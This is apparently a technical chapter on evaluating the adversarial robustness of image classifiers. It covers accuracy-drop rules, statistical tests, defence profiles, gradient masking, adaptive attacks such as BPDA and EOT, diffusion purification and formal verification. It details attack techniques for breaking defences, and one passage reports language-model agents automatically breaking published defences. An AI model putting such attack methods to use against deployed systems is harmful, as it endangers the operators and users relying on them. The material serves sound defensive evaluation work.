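### Testing the drop-and-threshold rule

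Suppose a provider applies the draft's rule with a threshold of 35 points. Besides models A and B, it tests a classifier that labels every image "cat". This constant classifier labels the 100 cat images correctly and all the others incorrectly, and no attack can change its answer.

| | Model A | Model B | Constant classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 94.0% | 80.0% | 10.0% |
| Accuracy under attack | 51.0% | 49.0% | 10.0% |
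| Accuracy drop | 43.0 points | 31.0 points | 0 points |
| Relative drop | 45.7% | 38.8% | 0% |
| Drop below 35 points? | No | Yes | Yes |

The only model that fails has the highest accuracy both with and without an attack. Using the relative drop instead would not help, because it ranks the three models in the same order.

Whether a model passes can also depend on how the provider combines the results of different attacks. With a threshold of 40 points, model A would pass on the average of the two attacks, a drop of 37.0 points, but fail on the worst case.

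A defender of the rule can reply that it covers only robustness and that accuracy is a separate requirement. The AI Act requires both, and ISO's draft describes robustness as building on an existing level of performance. Any sensible minimum for clean accuracy would exclude the constant classifier and, combined with the drop rule, guarantee some accuracy under attack. For example, a model with at least 75% clean accuracy and a drop of less than 35 points must get more than 40% right under attack.

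This reply does not resolve the comparison between A and B. Both have clean accuracy above 75%, and A still fails even though its accuracy under attack is well above 40%. If the provider raised the minimum to 85%, B would fail on clean accuracy and A would still fail on the drop.

Model A could also pass by becoming less accurate. If it misclassified 81 of the 430 images on which the attacks succeed even without an attack, its clean accuracy would fall to 85.9%. Its accuracy under attack would stay at 51.0%, so the drop would shrink to 34.9 points. A developer could produce this result unintentionally by choosing the version of a model with the smallest drop.

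The accuracy drop is still useful to people who plan around a system's normal performance. Under attack, A's error rate rises from 6% to 49%, while B's rises from 20% to 51%. A company that assigned staff to check A's usual errors would be less prepared for an attack than one that had planned for B's. But separate minimums for clean accuracy and accuracy under attack are better for deciding which models are acceptable, because improving a model can never make it fail them.

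### Sampling error and paired comparisons

If the minimum for accuracy under attack were 50%, A would pass and B would fail because of a difference of 20 images. Another sample of 1,000 images could easily reverse this. The usual 95% margin of error for a proportion p is

±1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

For p = 0.51 and n = 1,000, this is about ±3.1 percentage points, so the interval for model A runs from 47.9% to 54.1%. The interval covers only sampling error, not damaging changes that the attacks missed.

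The drop has its own margin of error. Every image classified correctly under attack was also classified correctly beforehand, so the drop is the share of images that go from correct to incorrect under attack, and the same formula applies. The drop is 43.0 ± 3.1 points for A and 31.0 ± 2.9 points for B. Neither interval includes the 35-point threshold, but the interval around a measured drop of 33 points would. The draft rule compares the measured drop with the threshold without allowing for sampling error.

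To compare A with B, it is not enough to check whether their intervals overlap. Both models faced the same images, and some images are easy or hard for both. The useful information is in the images on which only one model survives. Let b be the number that only A gets right under attack and c the number that only B gets right. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026), which compares two classifiers of medical images, gives the standard error of the difference as

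SE = √( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) / n

Suppose models A and B have accuracies of 51.0% and 49.0%. If b is 30 and c is 10, the standard error is 0.63 points and A's lead is 2.0 ± 1.2 points. If b is 120 and c is 100, the lead is 2.0 ± 2.9 points, so it could be due to chance. A reader given only the two accuracies cannot tell which case applies, and treating the samples as independent would give a margin of ±4.4 points in both.

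McNemar's test uses the same counts. As *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) explains, the test assumes that neither model is better, which would make b and c equal on average. The usual statistic is (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c), and a value above about 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. The statistic is 9.0 for counts of 30 and 10 images, but only 1.6 for 120 and 100. The evaluator should attack each model separately and pair the results by original image, because images altered to fool A would be a weaker test of B.

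A result that is not significant does not show that two models are equally robust. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* uses a separate test for equivalence, which two models pass only if the 90% interval for their difference lies within ±3 points. With b = 120 and c = 100, that interval runs from −0.4 to 4.4 points, which establishes neither a difference nor equivalence. Testing on more images may be the only solution. In an example in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), McNemar's test had about a 25% chance of detecting the assumed difference with 500 test items, and nearly 80% with 2,000. Low power is a concern in robustness tests because evaluators often use small samples to save computing time.

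### Random attacks and random models

Goodfellow treats repeated random starts as separate attacks, so the per-image count also applies to them if the model itself is not random. If attacks 1 and 2 were two runs of the same attack, model A's result would still be 51.0%, and an average of 57.0% "over two seeds" would be just as misleading.

When a model's output is random, a single wrong answer is not enough to count an image as broken. Goodfellow suggests submitting each altered version of an image several times and choosing the one the model misclassifies most often. The evaluator should then test the chosen image on new runs, because its success rate in the selection round may have been partly luck.

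Accuracy under attack is then the estimated probability of a correct answer, averaged over all images. If each of 1,000 images is run ten times, the margin of error should still be based on 1,000 images, not 10,000. Evaluators should also report whether the attacker can submit the same image repeatedly. If the system has a 90% chance of answering correctly each time, an attacker who makes ten attempts has a 65% chance of causing at least one error.

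### How far robustness metrics agree

Even the simple accuracy drop can rank models differently depending on the attack. In *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (2026), an undefended network loses 23.2 points of accuracy under FGSM but only 5.5 points under an L∞ attack with the same nominal ε. The paper attributes the gap to the attacks' different objectives. However, FGSM also uses an L∞ budget, so a thorough search within the same budget should reduce accuracy at least as much. The L∞ attack may have been poorly tuned, or the two values of ε may not mean the same thing.

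The paper also measures displacement, a geometric measure of how an attack affects a network. Under a very strong FGSM attack, accuracy drop and displacement rank three networks in the same order but give different sizes for the improvement. Compared with the undefended network, training against L∞ attacks reduces the accuracy drop by 16% and the displacement by 28%. Training against FGSM reduces them by 62% and 50%. A claim that a defence makes a model "twice as robust" therefore depends on the metric.

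Guo and colleagues calculated 23 metrics, some of which measure the quality of the test data, and found that models with higher accuracy under attack usually also did better on measures of their internal structure. One of the exceptions involved a metric calculated by moving each image in random directions until the model's answer changes and recording the shortest distance. On ImageNet, the undefended model scored 35.2, higher than three defended models with 18.1, 20.0 and 26.1. Random directions are a poor guide to what an attacker can do, and Guo and colleagues recommend this metric for robustness to random noise. The undefended model came last on a similar metric that counts the steps of an actual attack.

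The ImageNet results are little help in judging how well either metric ranks strong defences, because no model in the accuracy comparison kept more than 1.5% accuracy under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, where the defences worked better, AWP came first both in accuracy under AutoAttack and in distance along random directions. The paper's text describes another method, TRADES, as the most robust on small datasets under almost all attacks, but AWP beats it under every white-box attack in the CIFAR-10 table, so the table is the better source for citing the ranking.

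Metrics computed without running attacks have produced conflicting results. *ROBY* (2020) proposes a score based on a model's decision boundaries and reports that it correlates highly with attack success rates on three datasets. *RDI* (2025) disputes that score's reliability and reports that its own metric follows accuracy under attack more closely. The image tests in *RDI* compare the metrics with average accuracy over four attacks. This average can differ from the worst case by several points, as it does for model A, so a close match with the average does not show that a metric predicts robust accuracy.

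## Describing and testing a defence

When a developer adds a defence and accuracy under attack rises, either the model has become more robust or the attack has become worse at finding its errors. To tell which, a reader needs a defence profile, which describes what the defence does, its drawbacks and how the evaluator tested it. Existing documents supply useful categories for the profile, although its name does not come from a standard.

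### What a defence profile records

A profile should state how the defence works, at what stage of the model's life cycle it acts, which attack it is meant to stop, and whether it changes the model or adds something around it. It should also state how much the defence reduces clean accuracy, how much delay and computation it adds, and what the attacker knows about it. The European cybersecurity draft, prEN 18282, has a heading for this last item.

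ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Mitigation Strategy Report* (TR 104 222, 2024) sorts defences by whether they modify the model. Model enhancement changes part of the model, such as its parameters. For evasion attacks, the model enhancement measures are data preprocessing, model hardening and robustness evaluation. Model-agnostic measures leave the model unchanged and instead detect adversarial examples or restore inputs or outputs. If a supplier cannot update a model already in use, only model-agnostic measures are available. One sentence in the report gives model enhancement as the only option in this case, but this contradicts the report's definitions and is probably a mistake.

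Some techniques are hard to classify. In an earlier report with the same title, ETSI (2021) listed JPEG compression as model enhancement, although a supplier can compress each incoming image without changing the model. A profile should therefore state whether the defended model has the same weights as the undefended one. If it does, the evaluator can switch the defence off and measure what it contributes.

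*Robustness of Machine Learning Systems*, a white paper by Brink, van Stijn and colleagues from the Dutch research organisation TNO, maps defences to six phases of a model's life: preparation, training, operation, input, output and improvement. A defence can act in a different phase from the one the attacker targets. For example, having several models vote on an answer is a defence that acts during operation, but it may also limit the effect of poisoned training data.

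Brink and colleagues did not test the defences on their map. The map includes thermometer encoding and Defense-GAN, although Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had already broken thermometer encoding completely and Defense-GAN partly in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). A supplier can therefore cite the map to show where a defence acts, but not as evidence that it works.

The table applies these categories to four defences, for an attacker with full knowledge of the system.

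| | Adversarial training | Diffusion purification | Feature squeezing | Random resizing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | The developer trains the model on adversarial examples | A generative model adds noise to the image and removes it again | A detector compares the answers to an image and to a simplified copy | The system resizes and pads each image at random |
| Phase | Training | Input | Input | Input |
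| Changes the model? | Yes | No | No | No |
| Attack it should stop | Changes like those used in training | Changes that the noise drowns out | Changes that simplifying removes | Changes that depend on exact pixel positions |
| Main cost | Clean accuracy, training time | Delay, clean accuracy | False alarms, extra runs of the model | Answers that vary between runs |
| Hidden from the attacker | Nothing | The noise drawn | Nothing | The size and position drawn |

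### Four defences in more detail

In adversarial training, the developer attacks the current model at every training step and updates its weights using the altered images and their correct labels. If the attack takes seven gradient steps, each update needs about eight forward and backward passes through the network instead of one. Adversarial training does not slow the finished model. Brink and colleagues think the main difficulty is choosing examples that represent what the model will later face. Athalye and colleagues note that training only on L∞ changes gives limited protection against changes measured by other distances. The profile should therefore name the attack and budget used in training, and the evaluator should test at least one other distance.

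Purification tries to remove the attacker's change before the image reaches the classifier. A diffusion purifier first mixes the image x with random noise:

noisy image = √α × x + √(1 − α) × noise

A diffusion purifier adds noise to an image, a network trained to remove noise rebuilds the image in steps, and the classifier labels the result. The developer has to choose how much noise to add. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025) gives figures for DiffPure, a purifier that Nie and colleagues published in 2022. At a noise setting of 0.2, clean accuracy was 73.96% and accuracy under attack was 40.63%. At 0.3, they were 72.85% and 48.24%. At 0.4, both fell, to 61.71% and 41.67%, because the noise had begun to destroy the picture as well as the attack.

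The delay depends on the number of rebuilding steps, which can run to several hundred, though not all of them may be necessary. *ADBM* (2024) compares two sampling methods. With one, cutting the steps from 100 to one lowered a purifier's accuracy on clean images from 93.50% to 91.80% and barely changed its accuracy under attack, which went from 41.21% to 41.41%. With the other, cutting the steps from 100 to five lowered clean accuracy from 90.49% to 68.75%. A profile that gives the delay for one setting and the accuracy for another would be misleading.

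Feature squeezing detects attacks by comparing the model's answers to the original image and to a simplified copy, for example one with fewer colour levels or some smoothing. If the answers differ strongly, the system rejects the input. In NULL labelling, which ETSI described in 2021, the developer builds detection into the model by training it with an additional class for suspicious inputs. This counts as model enhancement, although it serves the same purpose as feature squeezing.

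Randomisation makes it harder for an attacker to prepare a change in advance. In a defence by Xie and colleagues (2018), the system enlarges a 299×299 image to a random size of up to 330×330 and places it at a random position in a 331×331 frame. This gives 12,528 possible combinations of size and position. A profile needs to explain the word "randomisation", because in TNO's map it also refers to collecting training data from varying sources, a measure against poisoning.

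### How gradient masking produces a high figure

A defence masks gradients if it leaves the attacker without useful gradients while the model still fails on altered inputs. For example, the two-input classifier from the explanation of FGSM answers "yes" if 3x₁ − 2x₂ − 0.4 is above zero, and an attacker with a budget of 0.1 can make it fail on (0.5, 0.4) by changing the input to (0.4, 0.5). A developer might add a step that rounds each value to the nearest 0.1 before classification.

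1. Rounding leaves the original input as it is, so the score is still 0.3 and the answer "yes".
2. PGD computes the gradient. A tiny change to the input makes no difference after rounding, so the gradient is exactly zero.
3. The attack has no direction to follow and never leaves its starting point.
4. The evaluator counts the input as robust. If this happens on every test input, accuracy under attack equals clean accuracy.

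But the input (0.4, 0.5) is still within the budget, and the classifier answers "no" to it. The defence even makes the attack slightly easier. The smallest budget that works is 0.06 without rounding and just over 0.05 with it, because rounding moves a value that passes the halfway point the rest of the way.

Athalye and colleagues call this effect shattered gradients, and describe two others. Randomised defences give stochastic gradients, which point in a different direction on every run. Defences that run a network many times in a row can make gradients vanish or explode, because repeated multiplication shrinks them towards zero or makes them too large to use.

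Several of the general checks on attacks can also expose gradient masking, including the test with an unlimited budget. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a multi-step attack could change every pixel across its whole range, which should have reduced accuracy to zero, but a network that reads ballot marks was still 16% accurate. The researchers attributed this to masking under the cross-entropy loss and refined a different attack, Auto-PGD. Another sign of masking, according to Athalye and colleagues, is a single-step attack that beats a multi-step one.

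A developer's own results sometimes suggest that the attack used to test a defence was too weak. Thermometer encoding replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, like the marks on a thermometer. Its developers combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy under an attack with full knowledge of the model. Adversarial examples made for a different model should have been a weaker attack, but they reduced accuracy to 67%.

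Masking also occurs in models with no component that blocks gradients. According to *Auto-ART*, Li and colleagues traced inflated results for TRADES, a form of adversarial training, to masking that appears under certain training settings. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) tested several adversarially trained models with 10 to 500 attack steps, and two, MART and UIAT, lost accuracy sharply as the steps increased. The paper proposes a rival method, so independent confirmation would be useful. Readers can run the same test on any model.

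### Adapting the attack to the defence

Once evaluators know why the gradient is useless, they can often replace it. For shattered gradients, Athalye and colleagues introduced Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attack runs the real defence to get the model's answer, but computes the gradient with a smooth function in place of the defence. If the defence rounds its input, the simplest substitute is a function that returns the input unchanged.

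In the example above, BPDA with a step size of 0.04 first moves the input to (0.46, 0.44). This rounds back to (0.5, 0.4), so the answer stays "yes". Since the substitute gradient is not zero, the attack continues to (0.42, 0.48), which rounds to (0.4, 0.5), and the answer changes to "no". The real defence has to stay in the forward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used the substitute in both the forward and backward passes, the attack became many times weaker against one defence and failed completely against another.

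For a random defence, the attacker averages the gradient over k random draws, a method called Expectation over Transformation (EOT):

average gradient = (1/k) × Σⱼ ∇ₓ L(f(tⱼ(x)), y)

Here tⱼ is the j-th random transformation, such as one size and position of the image. The attack then follows a direction that works for most draws. Ten draws per step were enough against a defence that switches off neurons at random. Xie and colleagues had called an attack over many more resizing patterns computationally "impossible", but averaging over draws broke their defence without trying every pattern.

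If a defence contains an optimisation loop, the attacker can restrict the search to inputs that the loop would leave unchanged, so the gradient doesn't have to pass through the loop.

A system that can reject inputs requires the attacker to achieve two things at once. The altered input must get a wrong label, and its suspicion score s must stay below the detector's threshold τ:

find δ ∈ Δ such that f(x + δ) ≠ y and s(x + δ) < τ

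The evaluator can run PGD on a combined loss, L − λ × s, and try several values of the weight λ. If λ is too small, the detector catches the adversarial input, and if it is too large, the classifier still gives the right label. If the detector uses rounding, the attack also needs BPDA. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) recounts that Carlini and Wagner defeated ten detection methods in 2017 by optimising against the quantity each one measured.

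A detector may fail even when the attacker ignores it. Athalye and colleagues attacked a classifier without trying to evade its detector, which judges an input by its distance from neighbouring inputs. The detector missed adversarial examples that the classifier mislabelled with high confidence. Evaluators should therefore include high-confidence examples and not stop each attack at the first wrong label.

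### Accuracy, missed attacks and false alarms

A detector's miss rate is the share of attacks that it lets through, and its false alarm rate is the share of unaltered inputs that it flags. Suppose a system receives 10,000 inputs, of which 100 are attacks. A detector with a miss rate of 10% and a false alarm rate of 2% catches 90 attacks and raises 198 false alarms. Its accuracy is (90 + 9,702) / 10,000 = 97.9%, which is lower than the 99.0% accuracy of a detector that never raises an alarm.

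Accuracy also depends on the mix of inputs. On a test set with equal numbers of attacks and unaltered inputs, the same detector scores 94% and the one that never raises an alarm scores 50%. The operator cannot tell from either figure that about 69% of alarms in the first setting would be false. The miss rate alone is also inadequate, because a detector that rejects every input has a miss rate of zero. Developers can lower either the miss rate or the false-alarm rate by moving the threshold, but this raises the other, so the evaluator should fix the threshold before the final test and report both rates at that setting.

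The report should also include results for the whole system, because a missed attack does no harm if the classifier still gives the right label. For unaltered inputs, the evaluator should report the share that the system both accepts and labels correctly. For inputs under attack, the evaluator should report correct answers, wrong answers and rejections separately. Whether a rejection counts as a success for the defence depends on the attacker's goal. For example, if a car rejects the image of a stop sign and shows nothing, an attacker who wanted to hide the sign has succeeded.

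### Re-evaluations of 2018 and 2020

Athalye and colleagues tested nine defences from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine papers claimed, without mathematical proof, that their defences were robust against an attacker with full knowledge. Athalye and colleagues kept each paper's threat model and ran attacks of between 100 and 10,000 gradient steps. They found that seven defences relied on obfuscated gradients, their term for gradient masking that results from a defence's design. They broke six of these seven completely and one partially.

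| Defence | Images | Published accuracy under attack | Accuracy under the adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| The same with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| PixelDefend, an early purifier | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0.0% |
| Removing and restoring parts of the image | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |

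For random resizing, the percentages refer to images that the model labelled correctly without an attack. Athalye and colleagues also counted an attack on this defence as successful only if the model gave a wrong answer in all ten runs.

Both defences that survived used adversarial training. The model by Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy under attack. Na and colleagues claimed only 16% for theirs, at half the usual budget, and the new attack reduced this to 15%. Combining defences did not help much. PixelDefend did not make an adversarially trained model more robust, and thermometer encoding with adversarial training was less robust than adversarial training alone. A profile for a combination therefore needs results for each part as well as for the whole.

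In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 more defences. By then, researchers knew about BPDA and averaging, and many papers included an attack described as adaptive. *TriShieldRAG* takes from this work the rule that an attacker must know how the defence works and be free to change strategy in response. Reusing an earlier adaptive attack unchanged doesn't meet this standard.

### Purification by diffusion models

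DiffPure's reported accuracy under attack has varied widely between tests. According to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025), its developers reported 70.64% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack with estimated gradients. The 2025 paper on the frequency domain reports 81.45% under BPDA with averaging, at a budget of 8/255. *ADBM* reports about 46% for a purifier of this type when the attack uses the full gradient and more random draws.

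These differences arise because the gradient has to pass through dozens or hundreds of denoising steps. *DiffAttack* (2023) attributes AutoAttack's failure here to vanishing or exploding gradients, high memory use and randomness. Many evaluators therefore relied on BPDA, which avoids computing the purifier's gradient. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) questioned whether BPDA was the strongest attack. *NADD* (2026) warns that the adjoint method, which approximates the gradient to save memory, can also overstate robust accuracy.

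Even researchers who computed the full gradient made mistakes. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) reports faults in all the earlier software for computing it. Some programs averaged too few random draws. Rounding in a widely used library could make the gradient calculation run the denoiser at slightly different times from the purification. Some purifiers use the original image to guide the denoising, and the programs left this path out of the gradient. After correcting the faults and using up to 128 draws per step, Kassis and colleagues reduced robust accuracy to below 17.19%.

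Part of this fall comes from a different way of counting. Earlier studies usually purified the final altered image once. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argued in *DiffHammer* that this understates the risk if an attacker can submit the same image repeatedly, and Kassis and colleagues also test several purifications. If an altered image has a 30% chance of a wrong label each time, ten submissions give a 97% chance of at least one error. If the system purifies the image 11 times and takes a majority vote between two labels, the chance of an error per submission falls to about 8%, but each submission takes 11 times as much computation. The chance of at least one error in ten submissions is then 56%.

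Counting doesn't explain the whole difference, because Kassis and colleagues also found much lower accuracy than earlier studies when they purified each image only once. In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues argue that averaging over all draws mixes conflicting directions, so their attack concentrates on the purifications that are easiest to break. Kassis and colleagues disagree, replying that ordinary attacks work better if the gradients are correct. In their analysis, the gradient steers the denoising network itself towards an image of the wrong class, so the attacker does not have to evade the purifier.

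Majority voting kept part of the robustness against changes within an ordinary budget. Kassis and colleagues defeated it with smooth changes spread over many neighbouring pixels, which brought robust accuracy to around 0%. *TARO* (2026), by another team, reports that the same attack also reduced two diffusion purifiers to 0.0% on CIFAR-10. The attack limits how different the image looks rather than the largest change to a pixel, so this result shows that the purifiers fail against this attacker but does not by itself refute a claim of robustness to changes of up to 8/255.

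*TARO* proposes a new purifier and reports that it remains much more robust under the same attack. The test used 64 images, so the 95% margin of error can reach 12 percentage points. It ran for 100 steps with 20 draws per step, whereas Kassis and colleagues used up to six times as many draws. The new purifier may well be better, but the evidence so far is too weak to treat it as the exception to the pattern.

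Simple transformations are much less effective against an attacker who knows about them. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested them on software agents that read web pages. JPEG compression left 40.0% accuracy against an attacker who did not know about it, and 8.3% against one who did. For added noise, the figures were 39.6% and 12.1%. The test used only 60 pages, but the 95% intervals for the two attackers do not overlap. Athalye and colleagues had already broken JPEG compression as a defence in 2018, using the simplest form of BPDA.

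### Whether a standard can require adaptive attacks

These tests depended on people who studied each defence and found its weak point. One could reasonably object that a standard cannot prescribe such work, because two laboratories would design different attacks and get different results. *Auto-ART* partly supports this objection, finding that no single procedure covers fixed, random, multimodal and agentic systems.

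Language models might be able to automate the testing of defences. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) asked language models to break 51 published implementations of defences and 24 simplified ones written for teaching. Each model worked as an agent that could write and run code. It had to run the defence, make it differentiable, try FGSM and then extend this to a multi-step attack. A defence counted as broken if its accuracy under attack was less than half its accuracy on clean inputs.

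The best agent on the published code broke 11 of 51 defences, and another agent broke 18 of the 24 simplified ones. The agents often got stuck on old software or on making the defence differentiable. They ran on models from 2024 and early 2025, so their success rates are a poor guide to what current models can do. The attacks cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, which is cheap enough for a routine first test. But an agent's failure to break a defence is weak evidence that the defence is robust, because human researchers had already broken some of the defences in the collection.

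A standard could also specify the effort and leave the choice of attack open. The evaluator would record the time spent, the number of steps, draws and restarts, the ideas tried, and the reason for stopping. Papers on purification already report some of this. *Divide and Conquer* (2025), for instance, reports 200 steps for PGD with averaging, 512 test images, and the mean and standard deviation of three runs. The runs use the same images, so the standard deviation reflects variation from the random parts of the test but not the sampling error from the choice of images, which can reach 4.3 percentage points.

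Under effort rules, a supplier might stop at the minimum. Athalye and colleagues reject artificial limits on computing because a defence that makes an attack take ten seconds instead of one is no more robust. Brink and colleagues, more practically, hold that a defence should make an attack require enough effort to deter the expected attacker. ETSI's 2021 report likewise accepts that a defence may suffice for some uses even if an adaptive attack breaks it. These positions are compatible if the report separates its claims. A supplier may claim that an attack takes too much effort for a particular attacker, but should then state how much effort it takes and not present the result as robust accuracy.

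Independent re-testing addresses a different problem, which is that developers have an interest in a good result. It requires working code and weights. *AutoAdvExBench* selected 211 papers with public code but reproduced the defences from only 46. The rest failed mostly because of outdated libraries and missing instructions. A standard could require suppliers to give a second laboratory a system that runs. It could also require a new attack after every change to the defence, since Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one that the evaluator constructs after the defence is completely specified.

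Under such rules, two laboratories would still get different figures, but others could check their attacks, and the lower accuracy would be the better estimate. These rules standardise testing less than a fixed test would, but a fixed test would stop measuring robustness as soon as developers designed defences around it.

### What a failed adaptive attack shows

A failed adaptive attack, like any other attack, gives only an upper estimate of robust accuracy. The failure is stronger evidence for the defence when more skill and effort went into the attack.

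*Keep It Real* (2025) describes a failed attack whose result could easily be mistaken for evidence of a strong defence. Its researchers attacked a diffusion purifier on 100 images with BPDA, using a second network to approximate the gradient. Accuracy under attack was 69% at 8/255. An earlier attack had reduced accuracy to 42.15% at only 4/255, so they concluded that their gradients were useless. They then attacked a weaker purifier, with nine diffusion steps, on 64 images that it had labelled correctly. This attack took two days on two high-end graphics processors and reduced accuracy to an average of 28.1%. With less computing time or no earlier result for comparison, they might have reported only the 69%.

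When an attack fails against a defence, a control can help show whether the attack itself was faulty. The evaluator runs the same attack code on the undefended model and on a deliberately weakened version of the defence. If the attack fails there too, the attack is at fault. If it succeeds on both and fails only on the full defence, the failure is stronger evidence of robustness, though the full defence may still mask gradients in a way that the weakened one did not.

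Repeated failures by independent teams to break a defence are better evidence of its robustness than a single failure. Accuracy under attack for the model by Mądry and colleagues fell only from 47% in 2018 to 44.04% under AutoAttack, which makes a large fall in future less likely. DiffPure's accuracy fell by more than 50 percentage points once other researchers corrected the gradients and allowed for repeated submissions.

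## Guaranteed and statistical bounds on robustness

Accuracy under attack is only an upper estimate of a model's robust accuracy, no matter how many attacks fail. A lower bound requires an argument that covers every permitted change to the input. Formal verification proves such a bound, while randomised smoothing guarantees one with a small, stated chance of error.

### Proved, disproved or undecided

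The main standard on formal verification is ISO/IEC 24029-2, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023). The evaluator describes the network as a mathematical function, states a requirement in the same terms, and uses a formal method to check whether the network meets it. The check produces a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. If the requirement is that no permitted change alters a correct label, a counterexample is an adversarial example.

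Most requirements are local, meaning they concern one test input. In one of the standard's examples, every rotation of a car image by up to 5 degrees must also get the label "car". A proof of this covers only that image, so the evaluator attempts one for each image in the test set. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model labels correctly and for which the evaluator has a proof. A global requirement covers all possible inputs. It suits systems in which each input value has its own meaning, such as aircraft collision avoidance, but not image classifiers, because nobody can specify which combinations of pixel values are valid photographs.

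The standard requires an evaluator to state the set of inputs, the set of outputs and the expected property, so a certified accuracy reported without a perturbation budget does not meet it. Comparisons between networks are accurate only if the task, inputs and objective are the same. As in ISO's draft on statistical methods, a stable output need not be correct, so the evaluator has to check correctness separately.

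### Interval bounds on a small network

The simplest way to get a proof is to calculate the range of values that each part of the network can take. Consider a network with two inputs that answers "yes" if s is above zero:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

s = h₁ − h₂ − 0.45

For the input (0.6, 0.4), h₁ is 1.0, h₂ is 0.2 and s is 0.35, so the answer is "yes", which is correct. The table shows the ranges when an attacker may change each input by up to the budget.

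| Budget | x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.55 to 0.65 | 0.35 to 0.45 | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.15 to 0.55 |
| 0.10 | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0 to 0.4 | −0.05 to 0.75 |
| 0.20 | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.6 to 1.4 | 0 to 0.6 | −0.45 to 0.95 |

The lower end of s combines the lowest h₁ with the highest h₂. At a budget of 0.05, this lower end is 0.15, so the answer is always "yes" and the property is proved. At a budget of 0.20, the range includes negative values, and the input (0.6, 0.2) gives s = −0.05, which disproves the property.

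At 0.10 the range also includes negative values, but no permitted input produces one. The lowest h₁ occurs only at x₁ = 0.5 and the highest h₂ only at x₁ = 0.7, so no input can produce both. Interval bounds do not account for this connection, so they leave the property undecided. The evaluator can prove it by splitting the range of x₁ at 0.6 and calculating the bounds for each half separately, because s is at least 0.05 in both halves.

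Verifiers automate this splitting with a method called branch and bound. The number of pieces can double with every split, so verifying a large network often exceeds the time limit. In *Clip-and-Verify*, Zhou, Chavez and colleagues describe formal verification as NP-complete, which means that no known method avoids such growth in the worst case. Better bounds reduce the need for splitting. A verifier that tracks how h₁ and h₂ depend on the inputs finds that s = 2x₂ − 0.45 throughout the 0.10 range, which gives the true minimum of 0.15.

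### The scale that verifiers reach

VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verifiers, gives each tool tasks that consist of a network, a property and a time limit. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the regular track had 3,373 tasks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. A deliberately simple tool that runs PGD and then calculates bounds without splitting found 1,007 counterexamples but only 544 proofs. An ordinary attack could therefore find most of the counterexamples, but most of the proofs needed methods that use more computation.

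The people who propose the tasks also choose them, so the winner's 94% success rate is not a certified accuracy. Some task sets leave out images that a basic method can verify, and many tasks do not involve images.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports that the largest network in the competition was VGG-16, as in the previous year. VGG-16 is an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but some of its tasks let the attacker change only a single pixel. The number of inputs matters as well as the size of the network, and some networks with more than 60 million parameters have only two to five inputs. The CIFAR-100 classifiers have up to 3.8 million parameters. The vision transformers, which use the architecture behind many current models, have fewer than 80,000, and their tasks use a perturbation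 budget of only 1/255. In a set of tasks for indoor robots, the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre.

For text, the proofs in the competition cover only part of the system. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a small network classifies the list. The proposers reworded each sentence in several ways and took the smallest box that contains the resulting lists. A proof shows that the small network gives the right answer everywhere in the box, but a new rewording may produce a list outside the box.

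A proof is also only as reliable as the software that produced it. The competition's organisers recorded 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for the fourth-placed tool, 58 for another and one for the winner. They deduct 150 points for a wrong result and award 10 for a right one. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but there is no equally simple test for a claimed proof. The organisers say that requiring proofs others can check is a longer-term goal. Rounding is another problem, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, which real networks do not use.

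"Verified" has a weaker meaning in some tools. SobolBox reports that a property holds when its search finds no violation, an approach its developer calls "high-confidence but unsound". For large networks, NNV includes a method that gives only probabilistic guarantees. A report of certified accuracy should therefore name the tool, its version and the kind of guarantee.

### Certified accuracies in 2026

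One set of tasks in the 2026 competition comes from six image classifiers trained to make their robustness easier to prove. Their developer, who describes them as state of the art, ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per model with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The last column of the table adds the images that α,β-CROWN did not finish to the certified ones, which gives the robust accuracy if all the unfinished images are robust.

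| Images and L∞ budget | Model | Clean | Certified | Unfinished | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
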